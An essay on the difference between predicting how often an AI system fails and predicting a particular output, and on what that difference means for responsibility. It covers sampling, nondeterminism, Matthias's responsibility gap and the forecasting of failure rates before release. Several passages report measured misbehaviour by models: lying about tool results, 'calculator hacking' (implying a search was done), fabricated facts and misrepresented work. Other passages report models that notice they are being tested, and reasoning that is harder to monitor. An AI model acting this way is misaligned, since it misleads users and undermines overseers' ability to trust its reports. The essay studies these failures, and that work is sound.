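# Predicting How Often an AI System Fails and Predicting What It Will Do: Knowledge, Control and Responsibility

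## What is the difference between predicting a rate and predicting an output?

The developer of an AI system can often predict how frequently it will go wrong without knowing which of its answers will be wrong. Philosophers and lawyers care about the difference because they tie responsibility for a harm to what people knew and could control. When chance affects a machine's behaviour, "knowing what the machine will do" can mean knowing how often it will fail or knowing what it will output in a particular case.

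Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers nurses' questions about drug doses, and 1 answer in 1,000 contains a wrong dose. Over the next 100,000 answers, the company can expect about 100 wrong ones. If the errors are independent and the rate holds steady, the count will fall between 80 and 120 in about 95% of batches of that size. But nobody at the company can identify any of the wrong answers in advance. The best guess about any given answer is that it will be right, and that guess is correct 999 times in 1,000 but misses every wrong dose.

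### Two kinds of predictability

Statistical predictability is the ability to forecast how often a kind of output will occur over many uses. The company has this, but it lacks case-by-case predictability, which is the ability to forecast a particular output before the system produces it. It lacks this because the assistant writes by sampling, picking each piece of text at random according to probabilities that the model assigns, so the same question can get a right dose now and a wrong one five minutes later.

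Someone can predict how often a system will fail without being able to predict a particular output, and vice versa. Suppose a hospital spreadsheet has a bug that doubles the dose whenever a patient weighs less than 10 kilograms. Anyone who knows about the bug and the patient's weight can predict the faulty result exactly, but they can't predict how many faulty results there will be in a year without figures on how many patients that small the hospital admits.

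A forecast of rates describes the model's behaviour distribution, which is the range of outputs the model can give in a setting and the probability of each. If asked for the dose of an antibiotic for a child of 20 kilograms, for example, a model might give the right dose in various wordings 99.2% of the time, refuse to answer 0.7% of the time and give a wrong dose 0.1% of the time. The manufacturer of a fair six-sided die chooses the distribution but not any particular roll. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, the communication scholar Martin Hilbert (2026) compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides, whose maker shaped the weighting through the training data, the architecture and later adjustments.

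The failure rate is the share of outputs or runs that go wrong in a specified way, in a specified setting. The rate can change a lot with the setting. Suppose that nine questions in ten concern common drugs, where the assistant errs once in 10,000 answers, and one in ten concerns rare drugs, where it errs 91 times in 10,000. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. On a ward where staff ask only about rare drugs, the rate would be about nine times as high, even though the software is the same.

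A failure rate also leaves out how bad the failures are. A hundred doses that are each slightly too low produce the same failure rate as ninety-five such doses and five tenfold overdoses. A risk profile gives a fuller picture by describing the kinds of harm a system can cause, and how often and how severely each is expected to occur. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) identified this gap in "probably approximately correct" learning, a mathematical theory of machine learning. The theory studies when a program that receives randomly drawn examples will, with high probability, arrive at a rule that errs on only a small share of cases. They point out that even this strong form of statistical predictability does not ensure that the rare errors will not be particularly disastrous.

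### What responsibility asks of a person

Moral responsibility here means being open to praise or blame for something. Philosophers usually set two conditions for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what happened. On one standard notion of control, described in the encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, this means that the person could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the act would or might bring about.

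In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, because he did not know what he was doing. The excuse weakens if a sign above the button read "Caution: activates treadmill" and he never looked at it, because then his ignorance is his own fault. If a third person had seized John's hand and pushed it against the button, John would fail the control condition even if he knew what the button did.

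Philosophers disagree about how much detail the knowledge has to contain. Some hold that John must have believed that an event of exactly this kind, Mary breaking her arm, might follow. Others hold that it is enough if he believed that someone might get hurt. The people who run the dose assistant believe that someone might get hurt, and they have an estimate of how often. Whether that is enough to make them responsible depends in part on which view is correct.

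A second disagreement, which bears directly on machines, is whether knowledge is part of control. Most philosophers keep the two apart, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, some treat knowledge as a component of control, so that you do not really control a thing if you cannot tell what it will do. Anyone who accepts this can infer directly from "nobody could have known" that "nobody was in control". The best-known argument about responsibility for learning machines makes that inference.

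### Matthias's argument

The debate over responsibility gaps takes its name from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A device comes with an operating manual that lists what it will do in normal use. The manufacturer transfers control to the user through the manual, because a user who knows how the device reacts can decide what to do with it. Responsibility passes to the user along with control. If the device behaves as specified and harm results, Matthias holds the user responsible; if it departs from the specification, he holds the manufacturer responsible.

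Matthias gives the example of a candle. Candles don't come with a manual, but nearly everyone in a society knows how to use one and what may happen while it burns. If a man burns down his house with an ordinary candle, Matthias holds him fully responsible. If the candle explodes, responsibility passes to the manufacturer, because candles don't explode in normal use and the user had little or no control over the explosion.

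For Matthias, then, the "expected behaviour" of a machine is a set of reactions. The owner of the candle knows that a flame will set fire to a curtain that touches it, so she can move the candle away from the curtain. She can do this without knowing whether her house will burn down tonight, and she has probably never seen a figure for house fires per million candles.

Learning machines, he argues, have no such manual. The argument runs in four steps:

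1. A person is responsible for something only if she has control over it.
2. She has control over what a machine does only if she can predict it and choose her own actions accordingly.
3. Nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, whether programmer, manufacturer or user.
4. So nobody has enough control over the machine's actions, and nobody is responsible for them.

Matthias spends most of his paper arguing that nobody can predict these machines. The programmer of a conventional program writes every instruction and can inspect and correct each one, but a trained neural network is a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its developers have to infer its behaviour by testing it. A reinforcement learning system, which improves by trial and error, may keep learning while it works, so errors are part of its normal operation and its behaviour may have changed since it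 was last tested. Genetic programming uses simulated evolution to write the software, which puts another layer between the programmer and the product.

One of Matthias's examples is an adaptive lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns and adjusts itself to cut waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which loses his firm a lot of money. The lift had changed its own parameters since installation, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented what it did that day. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

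Marino and Tamburrini set out the argument in much the same steps but object to the first step. Legal systems have long held parents, pet owners and factory owners liable for damage they did not control, so the argument shows at most a gap in moral responsibility. Their objection narrows the conclusion considerably but does not refute it, since a parent can be liable for a broken window without deserving blame for it.

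### Does the argument concern the rate or the case?

"Predict" can mean two things in this argument. On the rate reading, the machine is unpredictable if nobody can forecast how often it will misbehave. On the case reading, it is unpredictable if nobody can forecast what it will do on a given occasion. The argument works only if the word keeps one meaning throughout. Someone might accept that control requires prediction because it seems to require at least some idea of what a machine is likely to do, and then accept that learning machines are unpredictable because nobody can foretell the next output. The first reason relies on the rate reading and the second on the case reading, so the conclusion does not follow.

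Matthias's text leaves little doubt that his argument concerns predicting a specific output rather than a rate. He asks that a responsible person know "the particular facts surrounding his action". He says that the manufacturer could not predict the lift's specific behaviour in a given situation, though he grants that one might be able to prove mathematically that the lift will settle into the best possible average waiting time. In a footnote near the end, he concedes that statistical prediction may be possible and gives a made-up figure of 97% of lifts running within 1% of their best performance. But he writes that such a figure is "not a guarantee against errors of the machine", and so it does not help to settle who is responsible.

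If predicting an AI system means predicting its particular outputs, the claim that nobody can predict it is very easy to defend, at least for a system that samples its outputs. But the claim that control requires prediction becomes much more demanding, since a person would have to foresee the particular event to be responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, gives a counterexample to this requirement. A driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, and she could not have known that she would have a seizure on that trip. According to the chapter, few people would excuse her, because she knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter treats the owner of a self-driving car as being in the same position. He cannot say whether,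 where or when it will hit somebody, but he knows that such cars have this kind of accident.

A defender of Matthias can answer that the driver controlled her decision to get into the car, and that people blame her for that decision. Matthias leaves room for this kind of answer. In another footnote he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of that type without a proper warning about their dangers, but he calls this "a different point" from responsibility for what the lift did on the day. If he is right to separate the two, then knowing the rate may be enough to make a company responsible for putting the dose assistant on the market, while nobody is responsible for the wrong dose that a particular patient receives. He is not obviously right, because most people who blame the driver would blame her for the cyclist's injuries as well as for setting out.

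On the rate reading, it is reasonable to say that nobody controls a machine without at least a rough idea of how often it fails. But then the claim that nobody can predict learning machines is false of the invented assistant, whose failure rate the company knows. It may still be true of other systems. Marino and Tamburrini note that a manufacturer might be unable to certify even a rate, because the theory's guarantees provably don't cover some learning problems, and because good test results are evidence about future use only if the test cases were representative, which is hard to establish. Matthias's lift, which keeps learning in a building whose traffic keeps changing, is a harder case than a model that stays fixed after release. So on this reading there would be a gap for some learning machines but not for others, which is much less than Matthias claimed.

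Matthias has not softened his view since. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he speaks of AI "that works in ways that we cannot predict" and of a gap that is widening into an abyss. But one remark in the interview fits the case reading rather badly. Asked whether AI might take over tragic choices, such as which patient gets a ventilator, he answers that this would be worse than letting dice decide, because dice are at least purely random, whereas the AI's decision would rest on somebody's ideology and nobody could see how it came about. He doesn't object to the dice, even though a single roll is unpredictable. He objects that nobody can see which outcomes the AI favours, which is a complaint about its behaviour distribution.

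Matthias dismisses statistical prediction because it offers no guarantee against errors. That reason is also open to doubt by his own standards. No candle maker can guarantee that none of his candles will explode. At best he knows that explosions are extremely rare, and he could not have picked out beforehand the candle that exploded. Yet Matthias holds him responsible for the explosion.

He could reply that the exploding candle has a flaw in its construction, which someone could in principle have found and removed. A learning machine, he insists, cannot learn anything without making errors, so there may be no flaw to find. He applies similar reasoning to a system that looks for lung cancer cells on microscope images. Its designers tuned it to hardly ever miss a cancer, accepting more false alarms in exchange. Although they chose which errors would be common, he excuses them because they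 did the best anyone could and the limits of the machine were known beforehand. That reason has little to do with prediction, and it would not excuse a developer who could have done better.

The dose assistant falls somewhere between the candle and the cancer detector. With more work, the company could perhaps have reduced the assistant's failure rate to 1 in 2,000, but no amount of inspection would have found the particular answer that harmed the patient.

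## Why can a single output not be known in advance?

Nobody could have identified the dose assistant's harmful answer in advance, partly because of how a language model generates text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed list that usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Separate software, called the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

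Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example of a customer-support system with only four possible tokens. The model scores "look up the order" at 2.5, "escalate the case" at 1.35, "ask for clarification" at 1.0 and "deny the request" at −1.0. The probability of a token with score z is exp(z/T), divided by the sum of the same expression over all four tokens. T is the temperature, a setting that the operator of the model chooses. It leaves the scores alone but changes how strongly the probabilities favour the top one:

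| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects "look up the order", a number between 0.637 and 0.839 selects "escalate the case", and so on up to the top 2% of the range, which selects a refusal. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes a refusal more than twenty times rarer. Operators can also discard unlikely tokens before the draw, for instance by keeping only the 50 most likely. The operator's settings therefore help determine the behaviour distribution, although the operator doesn't choose the result of any single draw.

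Small uncertainties compound over a long text. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 steps. The sequence made up of those tokens is the most likely answer, but it appears only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power 20). Over 100 steps, the figure drops to about 1 in 38,000. Most of this variety is harmless, because the dose assistant can word a correct dose in many ways. Random sampling is dangerous mainly at the few tokens that state the number of milligrams.

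An operator can turn off the random draw by using a "greedy" decoder, which always takes the most likely token. This is what people usually mean by temperature zero. Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy text can become repetitive because the decoder picks whichever token looks best at each step.

### Variation at temperature zero

With the random draw switched off, the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports what happened when researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different completions, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens.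 At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. The scores the model gives to possible next tokens therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens have almost the same score, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

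Engineers had often attributed the variation to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation, because the computation gives identical results whenever the server receives an identical set of requests. But a user doesn't know what requests other people are sending. Other factors can also change the results. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran controlled experiments across hardware, software and numerical precision, and concluded that precision is critical for reproducibility and that evaluators often neglect it.

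When the lab replaced the standard arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions came out identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test on a smaller model. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how LMSYS built the same approach into its model-serving software, SGLang. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the SGLang version adds about 34% to the running time, compared with about 62% for the lab's version.

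### Repeatable is not the same as foreseeable

Sampling can be repeatable too. A program called a pseudo-random number generator calculates the random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. Hydari and Iqbal supply code in which two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small older language model, sample with the same seed and should produce exactly the same tokens. This repeatability requires the model, input, settings and arithmetic to match.

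If the company fixes the seed at 12345 and removes the rounding differences, the assistant's answer to a particular question is determined in advance. But knowing the seed doesn't help a person guess that answer. To find it out, somebody has to run the model.

The company also could not work through all the possibilities in advance. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a list of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens. This doesn't rule out a shortcut. Anyone can predict that a good model will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and a better understanding of how the networks work might extend such predictions to harder questions. For now, though, running the model is the only method that works in general. An operator can run it and check the answer before passing it on, which raises separate questions about control.

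A system without randomness can therefore still be predictable only in its error rate. For example, in *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They ran the networks at temperature zero from 4,096 randomly chosen starting points, for 2,048 steps each. From any given start, such a network should follow the same path every time, so the only chance element was the choice of starting point. The researchers measured the average error over all 4,096 starts, but to learn the error from a particular start, they had to run the network from there.

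Without its random draws, the dose assistant would give the same answer every time it was asked the same question. Its failure rate would then be the share of questions, rather than the share of answers, that it gets wrong. The company still wouldn't know which questions those were until someone asked them and checked the replies.

This helps Matthias in one respect. His claim that nobody can predict a learning machine's particular outputs does not depend on random sampling, so a critic can't answer it simply by pointing out that operators could turn sampling off.

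### Why long agent runs diverge

An agent is a system that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a web search or a database query, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model uses to write its next instruction. A different token can therefore change what the system does as well as how it words an answer. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a query for customers whose status is "active" differs by a few tokens from a query for customers whose status is "active" or "pending". The two queries return different records, and every later step builds on them.

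The arithmetic is the same as for tokens. If an agent has a 2% chance of leaving its most likely path at each step, it will still be on that path after 50 steps in about 36% of runs, and after 200 steps in fewer than 2%. The agent's environment also varies, because a web page can change or a database can time out even when the seed is fixed. Hägele and colleagues point out that random deviations usually accumulate over a run unless something corrects them, and that correction is often impossible because an agent's actions, such as sending an email, are hard to undo.

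Two runs of a coding agent can diverge and both succeed, for example by editing different files to fix the same bug. How often agents succeed when they repeat a task has to be measured, and this comes up later in the discussion of forecasting the risk of a particular case.

### Systematic and random errors

If a nurse asks the assistant the same question 30 times, it might give the same wrong dose every time, or it might give the right dose 27 times and a wrong one 3 times. *The Hot Mess of AI* tries to measure how much of a model's error is systematic, as in the first case, and how much is random, as in the second. It uses a statistical identity in which error equals bias squared plus variance. Bias, the systematic part, is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance, the random part, is how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. The paper's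 main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance, so 0 means that the model always errs in the same way and 1 means that its errors are entirely random.

The researchers tested frontier reasoning models from the summer of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs and questionnaires about behaviour relevant to AI safety. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they put 10 different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took 3 samples with each set, so some of the variation in those answers comes from the different prompts rather than random sampling.

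To split the error on software repairs into bias and variance, the researchers ran each of 500 tasks 30 times and recorded which automated tests the repaired code passed. If the code fails a test in all 30 runs, the error on that test is 1, all of it bias. If it passes in 15 runs, the error is 0.5, half bias and half variance. If it passes in 27 runs, the error is 0.1, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance. Under this formula, variance's share of the error on a single pass-or-fail test equals the pass rate.

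The most consistent finding was that, in every setting, the random share of the error was larger where models wrote longer reasoning or took more actions. Because harder questions call for longer reasoning, the researchers also split the answers to each question at their median length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the random share was noticeably higher in the longer half. Larger models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed level or rose with model size, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy.

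RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model that hardly ever errs gets a very high score if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The arithmetic supports him, since a model that passes a test 99% of the time is 99% "incoherent" on that test. He also thinks the results on model size are mixed and lean against the paper's emphasis, and that its conclusions about far more advanced AI are unjustified. In reply, the researchers conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that the accompanying blog post was sloppy in places, and they revised the post. They stood by the result on length, which they called extremely robust.

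*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* disputes what that result means. On many questions, a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. If so, the extra scatter comes from the questions and reveals little about the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the random share combines at least three failures with different causes and fixes.

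These objections mainly weaken the claims about future AI. They apply much less to the observation that matters for predicting outputs, which is that the same model often gets a question wrong on one attempt and not on the next. Once the company finds a systematic error, it can predict which cases will go wrong, as with the spreadsheet bug that doubles the dose for small children, but it can forecast random errors only as a rate.

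They are also easier to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Suppose the dose assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error on every question, independently each time. If it answers three times and reports the majority, the error rate drops to about 3 in a million. If instead it fails every time on one question in 1,000 and never on the rest, answering three times leaves the error rate the same.

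### What an operator can reverse and replay

Some of the unpredictability is a design choice. A company that runs its own model can choose whether to sample, and it can accept the extra computation needed for arithmetic whose results don't depend on the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes LLM-42, a method that enforces repeatability selectively and adds computation roughly in proportion to the share of requests that need it. The dose assistant's company could make the dose answers repeatable but not the small talk. A company that rents a model from another firm has less choice, because the provider controls the servers.

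Repeatability does let the company rely on answers it has already tested. If the assistant gave the right dose for a question last week, it will give the right dose to every nurse who types exactly that question, as long as nothing else in the system changes. The guarantee doesn't extend to a nurse who words the question differently.

Keeping the model fixed after release also lets the company reconstruct an answer later. Hydari and Iqbal say that operators can replay, or at least approximate, a problematic run if they logged the text the model received, the results its tools returned and the decoding settings. Matthias's lift would be harder to replay because it kept changing its own parameters. Even with a fixed model, the company needs good records. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that commercial providers change their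 systems without notice and that a seed does not ensure full reproducibility, so it advises researchers to archive the raw outputs as well.

A replay happens after the harm, so it can't satisfy the knowledge condition, which concerns what people knew or should have known when they acted. But it can show what kind of error harmed the patient. The company can ask the same model the same question 1,000 times with different seeds. If only one answer is wrong, the patient was probably harmed by a rare error. If most are wrong, the assistant usually failed on that question, and anyone who had tested it with that question would have found the flaw.

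## How accurately can developers forecast how often a model will fail?

The company can estimate how often the dose assistant fails on one question by asking it that question 1,000 times. To forecast the number of wrong doses in a year, the company needs a sample of the questions nurses will ask and someone to check the answers.

Suppose a pharmacist checks 3,000 such answers and finds no errors. The failure rate could still be well above zero. If it were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n tests without a failure. The pharmacist's result is therefore compatible with up to about 1,000 wrong doses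 in a million uses.

To lower the limit to 1 in a million, the pharmacist would have to check 3 million answers without finding an error, which would take about 25 years of full-time work at one answer a minute. This is why developers of large models use other models as checkers. Developers can use the same arithmetic to work out the smallest failure rate they are likely to detect with a given sample. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that a sample of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%.

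The rule holds only if the tests are independent and come from the same mix of questions as real use. If the pharmacist's 3,000 questions were all about common drugs, the 0.1% limit would apply only to common drugs.

### Replaying past conversations

In most safety tests, developers deliberately choose prompts that are likely to make a model misbehave. This helps them find failures but gives a misleading picture of how often failures happen in ordinary use. Models can also often tell that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they can.

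In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which tests a new model on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes it briefly, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full results. The researchers pick random messages from users' conversations with the current model, cut each conversation off after that message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade the new model's real replies the same way and compare the two rates.

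The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI prohibits or treats as sensitive, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to have finished a task. The data excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

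The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the real outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use, and looked at the real outcomes from 21 April. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

Replaying real conversations solved the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 99% in every group of conventional tests.

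The forecasts also correlated well with observed rates. Across 60 pairs of a category and a model, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts, which covers nine of the categories. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54%). Across all 27 cases, including smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

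The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Failure rates in GPT-5.4 ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies across categories, so anyone who knows roughly which failures are common and which are rare will get a high correlation. A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one, and overall the simulation did no better. For GPT-5.4, it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better and there was no statistical evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66).

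| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation helped most where failure rates changed substantially. Its forecasts were closer to the new rates than the old rates were in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. For example, the rate of lying about tools tripled, and the forecast was almost exactly right. Developers most want a forecast to predict such changes, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so developers can't use the simulation for those and the old rates for the rest.

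The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as though it had carried out a search. The researchers forecast a large fall in the rate, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. They write that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Where the large errors came from

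A forecast of this kind can go wrong because users start having different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model actually works. To separate the two causes, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 again, using real user conversations with it. Any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation itself, which turned out to cause most of the large errors. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

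Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was that they had generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because the web pages and files that a model consults may have changed or disappeared by the time of the simulation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would solve that problem but could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast.

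OpenAI's solution is to have another language model make up the tool results. It tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which its own employees had used a coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would give. This is good evidence of realism, but a simulated session can look real and still produce the wrong failure rate. OpenAI describes the match between the simulated and real rates for GPT-5.4 as "just about, within error bars".

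Even with better simulation, both the forecast and the observed rate would count only the failures that graders flag. If the graders miss half of all harassment, both numbers will be half what they should be, and the forecast can still look accurate. For categories that involve dishonesty, the graders also read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. OpenAI reports in the safety documentation for its newer GPT-6 Astra that this model's "monitorability", meaning how well an observer can work out from the reasoning what a model is doing, is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Forecasts for such models could become less reliable without any visible sign.

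A count also covers only the failures that somebody thought to count. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and no category for it existed beforehand. The researchers had a model search simulated GPT-5.1 replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour and found that this would have exposed calculator hacking before release. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new types of misbehaviour. They conclude that no new type occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000, provided that the search catches any type that appears at least ten times.

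OpenAI has already used the method for a release. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would be flagged as potential harassment before other safety filters took effect. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The accuracy of such an estimate does not by itself determine how much weight it should carry in the decision to release a model.

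### Forecasting from public conversations

All of this evidence comes from one company testing its own models with private data. Outsiders can't repeat those tests, but they can use public conversations in place of private ones. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of them and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly picked which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

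Sheahan and Carroll, who also work on OpenAI's method, ran the same test on five models. The correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. Those margins are wide, but the data were two to three years old, and about 3% of the conversations were only a greeting. In six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat, the source of the sample, contains hardly any conversations of that kind.

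Outside testers usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When the graders saw only the replies and tool calls, the average error in the dishonesty categories rose slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

OpenAI says its method can measure failure rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not occur in a simulation of a million, but about 100 can be expected in a service that handles a billion. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that, because of the scale of use, events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards.

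For very severe failures, what matters is often the chance of at least one. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n uses go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, a thousand tests have a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A million uses have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and three million have a 95% chance, in line with the rule of three.

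In reality, p differs from one question to the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Because models sample their answers, a query that draws a refusal on the first attempt may draw dangerous instructions on the five-hundredth. With n queries whose elicitation probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

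1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

This can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. The formula again assumes that the answers are drawn independently.

Elicitation probabilities also distinguish between questions that a pass-or-fail test treats the same. Two questions may both pass even though one produces a failure once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in 10 billion. If the failure is a specific harmful sentence, a developer can calculate its probability for each question without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's tokens.

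Jones and colleagues use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger deployment. Suppose the company tests the dose assistant on 1,000 questions. The tenth-riskiest question has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and the riskiest has 10⁻⁴. Questions as risky as the top one are ten times rarer than questions as risky as the tenth, and their exponent is a third smaller, 4 instead of 6. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have an exponent of about 2.7, or a probability of roughly 1 in 460. The riskiest of 100,000 will have an exponent of about 1.8, or 1 in 60. The company could forecast this serious weakness even though the assistant never gave a wrong dose in the test.

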